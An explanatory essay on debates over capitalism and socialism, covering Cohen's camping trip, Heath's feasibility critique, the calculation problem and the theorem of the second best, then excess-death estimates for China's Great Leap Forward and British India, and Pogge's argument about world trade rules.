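Cohen asks separately whether socialism for a whole society would be desirable if it were feasible, and whether it is feasible. He does not infer from the camping trip that it would work. He thinks the trip's principles are no less attractive in a large society, where it is enough for people to treat strangers with some of the goodwill they show friends.

Cohen considers two reasons socialism might not be feasible. People may be too selfish, or they may be generous enough but not know how to run an economy on generosity. He thinks the second, which he calls a problem of design, is the main obstacle. Campers can easily find out what everyone wants for dinner. In a large economy it is much harder to know what to produce, especially once people have the necessities and want many different things.

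Market prices help with this problem because they carry information about what people want. They also motivate producers, because producers keep the money. Cohen asks whether we could keep the information without the motive, and discusses a scheme by the political theorist Joseph Carens that tries to do so. Suppose a woman could earn 100 before tax as a surgeon or 40 running a small vineyard, which she would enjoy more, but taxes leave everyone with the same income of 50. She can still see from the wage of 100 that people value her surgery highly, and she becomes a surgeon because she thinks she ought to contribute, although it makes her no richer.

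The economist John Roemer proposed a scheme that demands less of people. Every citizen receives an equal share of the country's firms in the form of vouchers. Citizens can exchange their vouchers for shares in other firms and collect dividends, but they cannot sell them for cash, and the vouchers return to the treasury when the holder dies. This is a form of *market socialism*, in which firms compete in markets but private capitalists do not own them. Cohen thinks it would be much fairer than capitalism, and perhaps worth having even if it were somewhat less efficient. But it would still reward inborn talent, and people would still trade for gain.

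Cohen admits that nobody knows how to achieve the full ideal, but he does not think we can rule out ever learning how. He also sets aside whether opponents would block the change, and asks only whether socialism would work and last if people set it up. Under Williamson's test of remediableness, by contrast, such resistance counts against a proposal.

### Mickey Mouse's village

The philosopher Jason Brennan replied in *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014), which includes a parody of Cohen's book. Brennan's post *The Mickey Mouse Clubhouse Village*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, gives long excerpts from the parody. It describes a village of cartoon characters where Minnie Mouse owns a factory that makes hair bows, Clarabelle Cow makes muffins and Donald Duck has a farm. The villagers trade with one another but also hurry to help anyone in need. Brennan then imagines them becoming socialists.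 Donald seizes the farmland and causes a famine, and Goofy sends dissenters to labour camps.

The capitalist village is obviously better, but Brennan has compared an ideal capitalism with some of the worst episodes of real socialism. He admits this is a trick, and accuses Cohen of unknowingly making the same mistake by comparing ideal socialism with real capitalism. A fair comparison would use either the ideal forms of both systems or the real forms of both.

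This is a good objection to Cohen's remarks about greed and fear, since generous people could also trade, but it applies less clearly to the camping trip. Gilabert points out that people really go on such trips, and that campers are no less selfish by nature than anyone else. On his reading, Cohen thinks that different social arrangements bring out different sides of the same people. Cohen adds that people also behave like campers in floods and fires. Heath replies that emergencies are short. During a power failure in Toronto, some motorists got out of their cars to direct traffic, and a local commentator concluded that the city could do without traffic lights. The volunteers probably would not have come back every morning for years.

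Brennan (2014) also argues, in *What the Mickey Mouse Club says about Capitalism*, that ideal capitalism is better than ideal socialism. He holds that even morally perfect people would want private property, because many projects that give life meaning require lasting control over particular things. Minnie may care about her factory as a sculptor cares about a block of stone. Perfect people would also want markets, because large-scale trade benefits everyone. According to Brennan, ideal capitalism would also let people who preferred socialism set up a commune together.

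Gilabert answers that ideal socialism can offer much the same. A socialist society with markets could let Minnie run her workshop for as long as she liked, perhaps with limits on selling it or leaving it to her heirs. He thinks the main remaining disagreement is about equal chances. Brennan's principles guarantee everyone a decent life but allow one villager to be ten thousand times richer than another. Gilabert, unlike Brennan, thinks it is unjust if Minnie's niece inherits the factory while Goofy's son inherits nothing.

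Gilabert's more important objection is that Brennan neglects a third comparison, between the *best feasible* socialism and the *best feasible* capitalism. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Dominance Argument for Capitalism*, Brennan argues that we need not decide whether ideals matter, because capitalism is better both as an ideal and in the real world. But the Soviet record is evidence about an undemocratic, centrally planned socialism, and much weaker evidence about a democratic one with markets. Similarly, capitalism's record up to 1840 would have been weak evidence of how a modern welfare state would perform.

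On Gilabert's account, a socialist making a full case against capitalism must identify the right principles and show that capitalism falls well short of them. They must also describe a workable alternative that does better and show that people could reach it without unreasonable sacrifice. Cohen offers principles and a criticism of capitalism, but admits that he has no workable design for the full ideal.

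### Critique or complaint

Heath thinks a critique of capitalism is incomplete without such a design. He calls it *kvetching*, from a Yiddish word for griping, to complain about a flaw that every feasible system shares. For example, some people object that capitalism forces us to work. Every economy probably has to get people to do some unpleasant work, so this objection is only kvetching. It would become a critique if another feasible system needed less of this work or shared it more fairly.

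Heath thinks Demsetz was too strict in limiting the comparison to real institutions, because we often criticise an arrangement by proposing a better one that does not exist yet. But we should idealise both sides to a similar degree. If we assume that officials in a planned economy will be honest and well informed, we should not assume that the managers of capitalist firms will cheat whenever they can.

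A proposal is feasible only relative to some set of constraints, and we can choose how strict they are. Almost any economy is possible if the laws of physics are the only constraint, but far fewer are if human psychology must also stay as it is. It is hard to know how much of our psychology is fixed. Mary Wollstonecraft argued in the eighteenth century that the faults people saw in women came from their upbringing and would disappear in a more equal society. But Cuba and China tried to create a "new socialist man" who would work without material rewards, and largely failed. According to Heath, people now commit the nirvana fallacy most often by calling a proposal feasible under constraints so loose that it amounts to an ideal.

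### Six aims

Heath argues that most proposals for socialism fail because they are undesirable, not impossible. A government could abolish markets tomorrow if it used enough force. It could also make planning much easier by producing only a few hundred kinds of goods, but few socialists would give up contact lenses and anaesthetics for this. Heath lists six traditional socialist aims and roughly assesses how well today's welfare states, which combine capitalism with generous public services, achieve them.

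| Aim | What the economy should do | Welfare-state capitalism, according to Heath |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | produce about as much as a rich country does today | good |
| Equality | keep differences in income and status small | poor |
| Progress | encourage science, technology and culture | good, at least for technology |
| Personal freedom | let people choose and pursue their own way of life | good |
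| Non-coerciveness | manage without widespread force or harsh punishments | less good |
| Solidarity | protect people from major risks and encourage mutual support | poor |

We can achieve almost any of these aims without markets if we ignore the others. A large army base, for example, supplies its soldiers efficiently by giving them little choice about what they consume. It is harder to achieve all the aims together. Heath suggests calling a proposal infeasible if it does worse than the present system overall, with no advantage to make up for it, or if it does so badly on one aim that no reasonable person who cared about all six would support it.

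This definition makes Heath's conclusion easier to reach. When he says that capitalism has no feasible alternative, he partly means that he finds the alternatives unacceptable. A socialist who cares more about equality may disagree about what is acceptable, and might even say that capitalism is unacceptably unequal, which would make it infeasible by the same definition. Since capitalism plainly exists, it would be clearer to say that a proposal is possible but its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and then to argue about the drawbacks.

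### The calculation problem

Efficiency is the aim that causes socialists the most trouble. Suppose a factory can make the same shirts from cotton or from nylon. To know which is less wasteful, we need to know what else people could make with the cotton, the oil and the machines, and how much others want those other products. The best choice for shirts also depends on the choices made for sails and bandages, and vice versa. Economists call this the *calculation problem*. In a market, the factory can deal with it by comparing prices.

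The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners could not solve the problem, because without private ownership there would be no real market prices for machines and materials. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error, raising them during shortages and lowering them during surpluses. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no central board could collect all the knowledge it needed. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains, much of this knowledge is local and hard to put into words, and it changes before a distant planner can react. Prices let people adjust to one another without knowing why something has become scarce.

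The Soviet economy once needed over a thousand sizes and grades of ball bearing, and a modern economy requires hundreds of millions of decisions about what to produce, each of which depends on the others. Heath thinks this problem rules out any plan to let workers vote on production. Central planners coped fairly well while they could decide what the country needed, but struggled once they had to supply what consumers wanted. Heath adds that planning made the Soviet state more authoritarian.

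Recent authors disagree about whether artificial intelligence answers Hayek's doubt that planners can discover scattered knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can turn much of what only people on the spot used to know into data that a head office can store and use. For example, a large chain can now learn its customers' tastes from sales records, though a shopkeeper once knew them better than any distant executive. They expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, agrees that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but thinks Hayek's argument survives. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) simulates different methods of planning, but does not yet test whether they can discover scattered knowledge. The chain is also limited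 evidence for planning a whole economy, because it still learns from market prices what its supplies cost.

### What market socialism would keep

Because of the calculation problem, most socialists who propose a definite alternative now keep markets for ordinary goods and change who owns the firms. Heath argues that this leaves them with little to criticise, since most traditional objections to capitalism are objections to markets. Under market socialism, everything would still have a price, and people would still work for wages rather than for the sake of the work. Firms would still compete and seek profits, even if their workers owned them, and there would still be recessions and unemployment.

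Pollution would remain under socialism too. Heath points out that whenever an organisation divides decisions among its parts, each part can cause trouble for the others. University departments, for example, do this to one another even though they aren't seeking profit.

Even so, two systems can share a flaw and have very different amounts of it. Heath counts profits earned without working as a flaw of both capitalism and Roemer's market socialism. But in Roemer's scheme every citizen starts with an equal share of the firms, whereas under capitalism a small group may own most of them. By Heath's own test, a critic may object to an *excessive* amount of something that no economy can avoid entirely. Heath is right that a market socialist cannot condemn capitalism just for having competition or profits, but the market socialist can still object to how much inequality capitalism produces if the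 alternative would really produce less.

### The dismissed dress cutter

At the end of *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), Cohen describes how his father, Morrie, cut dresses in a garment factory until he was 69, when his boss let him go because there was too little work. Cohen thought this showed what is wrong with business, which gets rid of people when they can no longer produce what the market demands fast enough. He granted that this makes the economy more efficient, but thought it corrupts humanity by turning people into commodities.

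Heath asks which feature of capitalism led to Morrie's dismissal. Customers apparently wanted fewer of the dresses Morrie helped to make, so the factory needed fewer cutters. In any economy where people produce things for one another, what they should make depends partly on what others want. A socialist economy would also have to move people out of dressmaking when nobody needed more dresses. Morrie had no right to go on cutting them, so Heath concludes that Cohen was objecting to the division of labour rather than to capitalism.

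This is convincing about the job, but Morrie lost his wage as well. If the campers get tired of fish, Harry will have to stop fishing, but he will still get dinner. Heath has a good answer if the baseline is a system that keeps paying people to make unwanted dresses. But if the baseline is a system that offers Morrie other work or a decent pension, the need to move labour around does not explain why he should be worse off. Heath allows that one might object to Morrie's losing his job without a guarantee of another.

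However, a capitalist country can also provide pensions and retraining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) asks whether the wrongs people find in capitalism are contingent, or so much a part of it that only a different system could remove them. If a better pension would have been enough for Morrie, his case supports reforming capitalism rather than replacing it. Cohen would probably answer that no pension could remove the attitude he found in the dismissal. To make this a critique in Heath's sense, he would need to show that managers in some feasible socialist economy would treat surplus workers differently and not just pay them more.

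### The prisoner in the cage

The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis denies that critics need an alternative. In a passage that Heath quotes, Vrousalis argues that locking someone in a cage for no good reason is unjust even if there is no feasible way to be without cages, so some injustices may be impossible to remedy.

Heath replies that if nobody could be outside a cage, this seems a good reason for the prisoner to be inside one, and we should call his situation unfortunate rather than unjust. But suppose some guards lock a man in an unbreakable cage for fun and then lose the only key. They have wronged him, and he continues to suffer from the wrong even though nobody can now let him out. So we can recognise an injustice without knowing how to end it. The example doesn't quite establish Vrousalis's claim, though, because the guards could have left the man alone.

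Heath also considers a case where people could open the cage, but only with consequences that no reasonable person would accept. He says the prisoner's confinement is then unjust in one respect but not overall. This seems right if the prisoner has a deadly infection that would spread, but wrong if the guards have threatened to burn down the town if anyone opens the cage. The townspeople may be right to leave it shut, but the guards are still treating the prisoner unjustly.

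Cohen makes a similar point about human motives. As Bleeding Heart Libertarians summarises his view, murder would be no less unjust if people were unwilling to stop committing it, and the same goes for indifference to other people's undeserved misfortune. Schmidtz answers that what others are willing to do can change what I ought to do. If other drivers ignore red lights, I should slow down even when my light is green. Cohen could accept this, since the other drivers are still in the wrong. Heath quotes him as saying that the question for political philosophy is "not what we should do but what we should think", and on that view an ideal can be correct even if it makes no practical difference.

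A charge of *harm* depends more heavily on the alternatives. If every feasible replacement for capitalism would leave a worker at least as badly off, capitalism does not harm the worker relative to any of them. *Exploitation as Domination* (Vrousalis 2022) avoids this problem by treating complaints about exploitation as basically about domination, not harm. Shiffrin's account would also avoid it, because it counts an injury at work as a harm without any comparison. Critics therefore don't need an alternative to say that capitalism dominates or injures people, but they do need one to say that workers are worse off under capitalism than they could be.

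They also need one if they want to recommend a change. Heath, in *Anatomy of a kvetch*, agrees with most of the usual complaints about capitalism but thinks they do not add up to a case against the whole system. He suspects that most critics, if they had to choose among feasible economies, would pick a regulated market with a generous welfare state. Cohen replies to this kind of argument that people who dismiss an ideal because it is out of reach may also miss chances to move closer to it. He cites health care and education as areas where societies have already organised production and distribution more communally.

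### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Moving closer to an ideal is not always an improvement. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general version of this point, the *theorem of the second best*. Suppose the best outcome requires several conditions, and one of them cannot be met. The best achievable outcome may then require departing from the others too, and satisfying one more of them can make things worse.

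For example, suppose one company makes all of a region's cement. The number of tonnes it sells is 100 minus the price, so at a price of 60 it sells 40 tonnes. Each tonne costs 20 to make and does 48 worth of damage to people's health, which the company does not pay for. Unlike this market, the ideal has competition and a pollution tax of 48 per tonne. The table shows the value of the cement to buyers, minus the cost of making it and the damage to health.

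| Policy | Tonnes sold | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | 480 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | −640 |
| Monopoly with the tax | 16 | 384 |
| Competition with the tax | 32 | 512 |

Competition and the tax together bring a gain of 32, but either one alone makes things worse. Competition alone lowers the price to 20, so people buy far more cement and pollution doubles. The tax alone makes the monopoly, which was already producing little more than the ideal amount, cut its output to half the ideal. If political resistance makes the tax impossible, keeping the monopoly is better than introducing competition, even though the untaxed monopoly has neither feature of the ideal.

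Moving partway towards Cohen's ideal may also leave people worse off. Carens's scheme requires both equal incomes and a strong sense of duty. If a government equalised incomes before people had that sense of duty, the surgeon might choose her vineyard, and patients could end up worse off than under capitalism. The theorem is just as much a problem for defenders of free markets, because removing a single regulation may bring an economy closer to perfect competition and still make people worse off, as breaking up the cement company would.

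Demsetz's advice, as Heath describes it, is to compare the available arrangements with the ideal and choose the one that diverges from it least. Given the theorem, this works if we measure the divergence by results, since an untaxed monopoly is only 32 short of the best outcome, but not if we count how many features of the ideal each arrangement has. Similarly, to tell whether market socialism would be better than capitalism, we have to predict how people would actually live under each rather than ask which is more like a camping trip.

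## Excess deaths in India and China: counting the victims of an economic system

One way to compare how people fare under different economic systems is to count how many of them die. When critics say that capitalism or communism killed millions, they usually include people who died of hunger and disease as well as people whom someone killed on purpose. They count *excess deaths*, the deaths that occurred minus those we would expect at some reference death rate:

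excess deaths = (actual death rate − reference death rate) × population × number of years

The number of excess deaths depends on the baseline, which is the death rate used for comparison. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 30 in every thousand die each year for ten years. If the baseline is 25 per thousand, there are 5 million excess deaths. If it is 20, there are 10 million. If it is 35, the country has 5 million fewer deaths than expected.

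Kucharski's *Excess mortality or excessive assumptions?* quotes the nineteenth-century statistician William Farr, who wrote that "the death-rate is a fact; anything beyond this is an inference". It gives the recent example of a chart that took Sweden's average for 2017 to 2019 as normal. The chart implied that more Swedes would have died in the following years without the Covid pandemic, which Kucharski doubts.

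To know how many deaths a system caused, we would need the death rate without it. Nobody can observe that rate, so people substitute an earlier rate from the same place, the rate in another place, or a projection from past trends.

### China's famine and India's ordinary years

The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen made a much-quoted comparison of this kind in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). In the mid-twentieth century, China and India were both extremely poor, and life expectancy in both was about 40 years. Late in 1957 China began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise quickly. By 1960 grain output per head was 30 percent lower than before the campaign. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, so the government greatly overestimated its grain supply. It took 28 percent of the 1959 crop, up from 17 percent or less before the campaign,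 and kept exporting grain while people starved. Drèze and Sen cite estimates of 16.5 to 29.5 million excess deaths, measured against China's death rate just before the famine.

India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, despite several severe droughts. Drèze and Sen give much of the credit to newspapers and opposition parties, which make it hard for a government to ignore starvation. But the press pays less attention to ordinary hunger and disease, which killed many more people in India than in China. In 1986 India's death rate was 12 per thousand and China's was 7. India had 781 million people, so the difference of 5 per thousand comes to 3.9 million excess deaths a year. At that rate, India had as many excess deaths every eight years as China had in the whole famine, even by the highest of these estimates.

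China's official death rate was probably too low. The demographer Judith Banister estimated it at 8.0 per thousand for 1984. Using her figure lowers India's excess deaths to 3.1 million a year, which would still match the famine's death toll in about nine and a half years.

However, the two tolls have different baselines. The famine was a loss compared with China's own recent past, while India's 3.9 million deaths a year were a missed gain compared with what another country had achieved. India's death rate was 14.9 in 1971, so measured against its own past, India had about 2.3 million fewer deaths than expected in 1986. A child who dies of diarrhoea has lost her life whichever baseline is used, but the complaint against the government is different, because China's rulers took food away and India's did not provide the health care that might have saved her.

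China's death rate is not the kind of ideal Demsetz criticized, because China was a real country that started out about as poor as India. Drèze and Sen argue that China achieved this rate mainly through public health care and food distribution. From a cross-country statistical comparison, they estimate that without unusually good public support, China's income per head would have had to grow 5 to 7 percentage points faster every year from 1960 to 1985 to reduce child deaths as much.

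It seems India could have matched China's health gains without the dictatorship that made the famine possible. The Indian state of Kerala is good evidence for this, since it had achievements comparable to China's under the same national constitution and with the same free press as the rest of India. Sri Lanka, which was also very poor, had a life expectancy of 70.

But Kerala also makes it harder to blame capitalism for the missed gain, since it had much the same economic system as Indian states where far more children died. India in 1986 was a mixed economy with considerable state planning, which makes it a poor test of what free markets do.

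The same calculation would now favour India. AffairsCloud's *SRS 2023 Report* says India's death rate had fallen to 6.4 per thousand by 2023, and Vision IAS's *Sample Registration System (SRS) Statistical Report 2024* (2026) gives the same figure for 2024. The Standard's *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born* reports 10.93 million deaths in China in 2024, or about 7.8 per thousand. By Drèze and Sen's method, China would have about 1.9 million excess deaths a year relative to India.

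China's population is older than India's, which raises its crude death rate, the number of all deaths divided by the whole population. India's lower crude rate today therefore does not show that it is the healthier country. As a population ages, its crude rate can rise even while people of every age become healthier. Life expectancy does not depend on how many old people a country has. In 1986, China had both a lower crude death rate than India and a life expectancy roughly ten years longer.

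### How many died in the Great Leap Forward?

Estimates of the famine's death toll vary even among people who agree that the Chinese government was largely responsible. The Dublin Review of Books gives a range from an implausible two or three million to fifty or sixty million. Econlib's *Mao's Great Famine* (2011) quotes the historian Frank Dikötter, who wrote that at least 45 million people died "above a normal death rate" between 1958 and 1962.

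Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, questions the normal death rate Dikötter used to calculate excess deaths. Dikötter used 10 per thousand, but the rate just after the 1949 revolution was probably about 25, and Ó Gráda thinks it very unlikely that the Communists cut it so far in under a decade. China had roughly 650 million people, so each additional death per thousand in the normal rate lowers the estimated toll by about 650,000 a year, or more than 3 million over five years. Other things being equal, raising the normal rate from 10 to 15 would lower the estimate by about 16 million. Population historians had proposed totals between 18 million and 32.5 million. The London Review of Books' *Tombstone* is less critical of Dikötter, calling his figure 10 million higher than most experts' but "not preposterous".

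Ó Gráda adds that if the Communists really had reduced the death rate to 10 per thousand, they would have saved over thirty million lives before the famine began, and that "one can hardly have it both ways." He is right that anyone who measures famine deaths against that low rate must also credit the government with the improvement. But the lives saved do not cancel the deaths, because the people who starved in 1960 were not compensated by the survival of others who might have died of smallpox in 1955.

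Ó Gráda also points out that China was one of the poorest countries in the world, perhaps the poorest, and had suffered terrible famines for at least a century. He found that regional income and the size of the harvest shortfall explain about half the variation in excess deaths across China. He thinks the Leap would have done much less damage if the country had been twice as rich. This poverty does not excuse the government, because a policy can cause deaths that it would not have caused in a richer country, just as a blow can kill someone with a thin skull. The Leap also partly caused the poor harvests. Bad weather may have contributed, though researchers disagree about how much.

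### British India: 50 million or 165 million

Writers on the left have made a similar calculation about capitalism. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, argue that the spread of capitalism made people in much of the world poorer, shorter and more likely to die early. As part of their case, they estimate excess deaths in India under British rule.

Their death rates come from demographers' reconstructions based on the colonial censuses. They compare these rates with India's own rate in the 1880s, 37.2 per thousand, and with the average rate in England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, about 27.2 per thousand. The table shows their results and the populations their totals imply.

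| Decade | Deaths per thousand a year | Population | Excess over India in the 1880s | Excess over early modern England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–90 | 37.2 | 270 million | none, by definition | 27 million |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 282 million | 21 million | 49 million |
| 1901–10 | 39.9 | 292 million | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1911–20 | 44.2 | 304 million | 21 million | 52 million |
| Total | | | 50 million | 165 million |

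In the 1890s, the death rate was 7.4 per 1,000 people above the Indian reference. In a population of 282 million, that is about 2.1 million excess deaths a year, or 21 million over the decade.

Using the English reference rate adds 115 million excess deaths to the total. About 27 million of these come from including the 1880s, which have no excess deaths when that decade is the reference. The other 88 million come from expecting 10 fewer deaths per thousand people in each of the next thirty years. Over the forty years, lowering the reference rate by one death per thousand adds about 11.5 million excess deaths.

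The best-known figure lies between the two. In their Al Jazeera article *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*, Sullivan and Hickel acknowledged that the exact number depends on the baseline, but put it in the vicinity of 100 million. They did not derive this number from a particular reference rate. To get it from the table, we would have to assume a normal death rate of about 33 per thousand, and they give no reason to think this was the normal rate anywhere.

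### What was normal for India?

Using the 1880s as the baseline compares India with itself, with deaths measured in the same way. But the British had ruled Bengal since 1757, so this baseline treats a death rate that colonial rule may already have raised as normal. Sullivan and Hickel therefore call the estimate of 50 million excess deaths conservative. However, the 1880s fell between the great famines of 1876–78 and those of the late 1890s. If the decade's death rate was unusually low for the time, using it as the baseline overstates the later rise.

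Sullivan and Hickel compare death rates in India in Queen Victoria's time with those in England in Shakespeare's time. They use England as a stand-in for India before colonisation, for which nobody has reliable death rates. They chose it because the economic historian Robert Allen has suggested that Indian living standards around 1600 were similar to those of Western Europe.

This requires two inferences, from wages to living standards and from living standards to deaths. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy doubts the first. He explains in *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines* that the early wage records contain little information about who earned the money or for what work. Employers often paid whole families or groups in earlier centuries but hired individuals by the day in the nineteenth, so wages could appear to fall without anyone becoming poorer. The economist Tamoghna Halder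 replies in *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023) that Roy ignores other long-run wage series, including some for southern India.

Even if the wages were similar, the death rates may have differed. India had a different climate and different diseases, so the same income might have kept fewer people alive. In a second reply, *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023), Roy points out that demographers who disagree about much else agree that India's population hardly grew before colonial rule, and they infer that its death rate was high. This follows only if the birth rate was high too, since a population also stays the same size when few people are born and few die. If the precolonial death rate was 40, the excess for 1881 to 1920 would be about 18 million, but at 41.5 there would be none.

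Sullivan and Hickel, in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, reply that England reached its mortality rate without modern medicine, vaccines or sanitation, so it was hardly a demanding standard. This is a good answer to the charge that the standard is utopian, but it does not show that India had ever met it, or would have met it by 1881 if the British had stayed away.

### Did British rule cause the difference?

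An excess-death calculation measures the difference between two death rates without identifying its cause. The clearest example is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed some 20 million people in India, according to a figure that Sullivan and Hickel themselves use. Without these deaths, the excess for 1911–20 over the 1880s falls from 21 million to about 1 million, and the total from 50 million to about 30 million.

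Leaving out all the influenza deaths may go too far. Sullivan and Hickel cite the historian Mike Davis, who argues that influenza was so deadly in northern and western India because the British had requisitioned grain and left people malnourished. But influenza also killed many people in countries that Britain did not rule. The relevant number is how many additional Indians died of influenza because they were malnourished, and the total of 50 million does not separate those deaths from the rest.

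Roy makes a similar point about the famines. India's driest year in over a century of records was 1877, when rainfall was 30 percent below average. The rains failed badly again in 1896 and 1899. The worst famines struck the Deccan, a dry plateau in the south without rivers fed by Himalayan snow. Roy asks why the north was spared if colonial rule was to blame.

According to Sullivan and Hickel, the 1877 famine killed over 1.2 million people in India's northern provinces, and the north's death rate, already 41.2 per thousand in the 1890s, reached 47.6 over the next decade, well above the south's. Roy replies that the north's population rose at every census between 1871 and 1901. But a population can grow even when many people die unnecessarily, as long as births exceed deaths.

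Halder offers a better way to separate the effects of policy from those of weather. Within a single famine, districts with similar droughts had very different death tolls, depending partly on relief, grain exports and access to railways. Rainfall cannot explain a difference between equally dry districts. Halder doesn't estimate how many deaths policy explains, but comparing such districts could produce an estimate.

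The two sides also disagree about what the government could have done. Roy thinks it lacked the money, information and transport to stop a severe drought from becoming a famine. He adds that upper castes kept others away from safe water, which no relief policy could quickly change. Halder replies that the official Richard Temple provided relatively generous relief in Bihar in 1874, but three years later allowed famine victims in the Deccan only about a pound of grain a day, in return for hard labour. This is evidence that the government could have done more, though feeding Bihar may have been easier than feeding the Deccan. Sullivan and Hickel add that Britain exported millions of tons of Indian grain even during the worst droughts, whereas Mughal emperors had banned exports and handed out food.

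Roy cites research by the economist Martin Ravallion, which found that exports fell after bad harvests, so trade tended to steady the amount of food in India. Halder points out that Ravallion also found this effect was weak in the short run, when starving people need food. The two findings are compatible, because exports could fall in a bad year and still be large enough to cause deaths.

Famines in the Deccan largely ended after 1900, while the British still ruled India. Roy thinks that any good theory must explain this, and credits railways, irrigation and rules for famine relief. Halder agrees that railways helped but calls this a by-product, since the British did not build them to prevent famine. The builders' intentions matter when we judge them, but don't change how many deaths the railways prevented. Japan built railways without becoming a colony, and India might have done the same,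 so it is not obvious that the Raj deserves credit for every life they saved.

### The same test for both systems

People often compare such death tolls. Marxist.ca's *Death toll of British imperialism in India shows hypocrisy of anti-communists* (2023) compares the 100 million deaths in India with the 100 million that critics attribute to communism worldwide. The comparison is fair only if both tolls are measured against the same kind of baseline.

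We can see how much the choice of reference matters by exchanging the references. With Dikötter's normal rate of 10 per thousand, British India would have had about 360 million excess deaths between 1881 and 1920. Critics of communism would rightly object that no poor country could have had such a low death rate then. If we instead used late colonial India as the reference for China, the worst famine in history would have no excess deaths, because British India's average death rate from 1921 to 1950 was higher than China's during the famine years of 1959 to 1961. Sullivan and Hickel make this comparison to criticize the British, and it is a powerful criticism.

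A more even-handed test would compare each place with its own recent past and leave out deaths that would have happened anyway. By that test, the Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 15 to 30 million people in about four years, and few scholars doubt that government policy caused most of these deaths. British India had about 30 million excess deaths over thirty years, excluding influenza, but how many of them policy caused is much less certain. This comparison makes China look worse partly because its death rate had fallen so much before the famine, while India's was already very high.

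Even if a government caused the deaths, blaming its economic system requires a further argument. Sullivan and Hickel attribute China's famine to dictatorship and censorship, but its health gains to socialist policy. They attribute British India's deaths to capitalism, although British India was not a democracy either. A defender of markets could just as easily blame India's famines on colonial dictatorship and China's on socialism.

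They also connect a rise in China's infant mortality, from 37 per thousand births in 1978 to 50 in 1984, with the move towards capitalism. The figures come from Drèze and Sen, who also report that infant mortality fell from about 37 to 34 among boys but rose from about 38 to 67 among girls. Rural health care worsened after the reforms, but this alone would not explain why only girls became more likely to die. Drèze and Sen suspected that the one-child policy, which began in 1979, had led some parents who wanted a son to neglect or kill their daughters. A birth limit is not a feature of capitalism, so it would be wrong to count all of these deaths against it.

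We can also test whether a system causes famine by looking at periods when the system stayed the same and other things changed. China kept its planned economy for almost two decades after 1961 without another famine on that scale. India kept private property and markets after independence and has had no large famine since. Neither planning nor private ownership makes famine inevitable, though either might make it more likely. To find out, we would need to compare many countries under each system, including those that had no famine.

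## World trade rules and severe poverty: Pogge, Risse and Patten

Comparing countries can tell us how much their own policies affect poverty, but not much about the effect of rules that apply to all of them. If everyone in a class has the same teacher, we can't measure the teacher's influence by comparing the students' marks. The philosopher Thomas Pogge uses a similar analogy to criticise economists who explain poverty only by what happens inside poor countries, a mistake he calls *explanatory nationalism*. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he argues that rich countries harm the world's poor by imposing an unjust global order on them.

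This order includes the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules Pogge thinks favour the rich. They let rich countries keep high tariffs and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on farm subsidies, while poor countries have to open their markets. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why ‘We’ Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, describes two other rules that Pogge objects to. Under the *resource privilege*, whoever controls a country can sell its oil and make the buyer the legal owner, even if the seller took power in a coup. Under the *borrowing privilege*, the same ruler can borrow in the country's name and leave the debt to later governments. Pogge thinks both rules encourage coups and help dictators oppress people.

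His argument has roughly five steps.

1. People have a strict duty not to harm others, and at most a weaker duty to help those they have not harmed.
2. The governments of rich countries, together with the elites of many poor ones, impose the global order on everyone else.
3. Severe poverty is a foreseeable result of this order, and a feasible alternative would avoid most of it.
4. An order that foreseeably and avoidably leaves people without basic necessities is unjust, and imposing an unjust order on people harms them.
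5. So rich countries and their citizens are harming the global poor, as well as failing to help them.

Libertarians usually accept step 1, so Pogge hopes to persuade them without first proving that the duty to help is strong. *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties* (Daskal 2013) quotes Pogge's example of two rich people. One saves $80 by not sponsoring a child in Mali, who then dies, while the other kills such a child to gain $80. Pogge thinks the killer acts worse. If his argument works, citizens of rich countries can no longer assume that they have only failed to sponsor the child.

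### Which world should we compare with ours?

Suppose a cotton farmer earned $4 a day under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO. She earns $5 under the WTO, and would earn $8 if rich countries stopped subsidising their own cotton growers. The WTO has benefited her by $1 a day compared with the GATT, but harmed her by $3 a day compared with a fairer treaty. As Patten points out, Pogge cannot claim that the WTO causes poverty without specifying what would replace it, and Pogge suggests a less burdensome treaty.

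For the global order as a whole, there are at least four baselines to choose from:

- **The past.** We compare how poor people live now with how they lived 50 or 200 years ago.
- **A world without European conquest.** We ask how Africa, Asia and the Americas would have developed if Europeans had never colonised them.
- **A state of nature.** We imagine people with no shared institutions and fair access to land and other resources, somewhat like the baseline in Nozick's proviso.
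- **A minimally just order.** We imagine rules under which everyone's human rights are fulfilled as far as this is reasonably possible.

Pogge discusses all four but bases his main argument on the last, which is a moralised baseline. He keeps the standard minimal so that people with different views of justice can accept it. Most people think justice requires more than human rights, but he only needs them to agree that it requires at least that.

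### Two hundred years of progress

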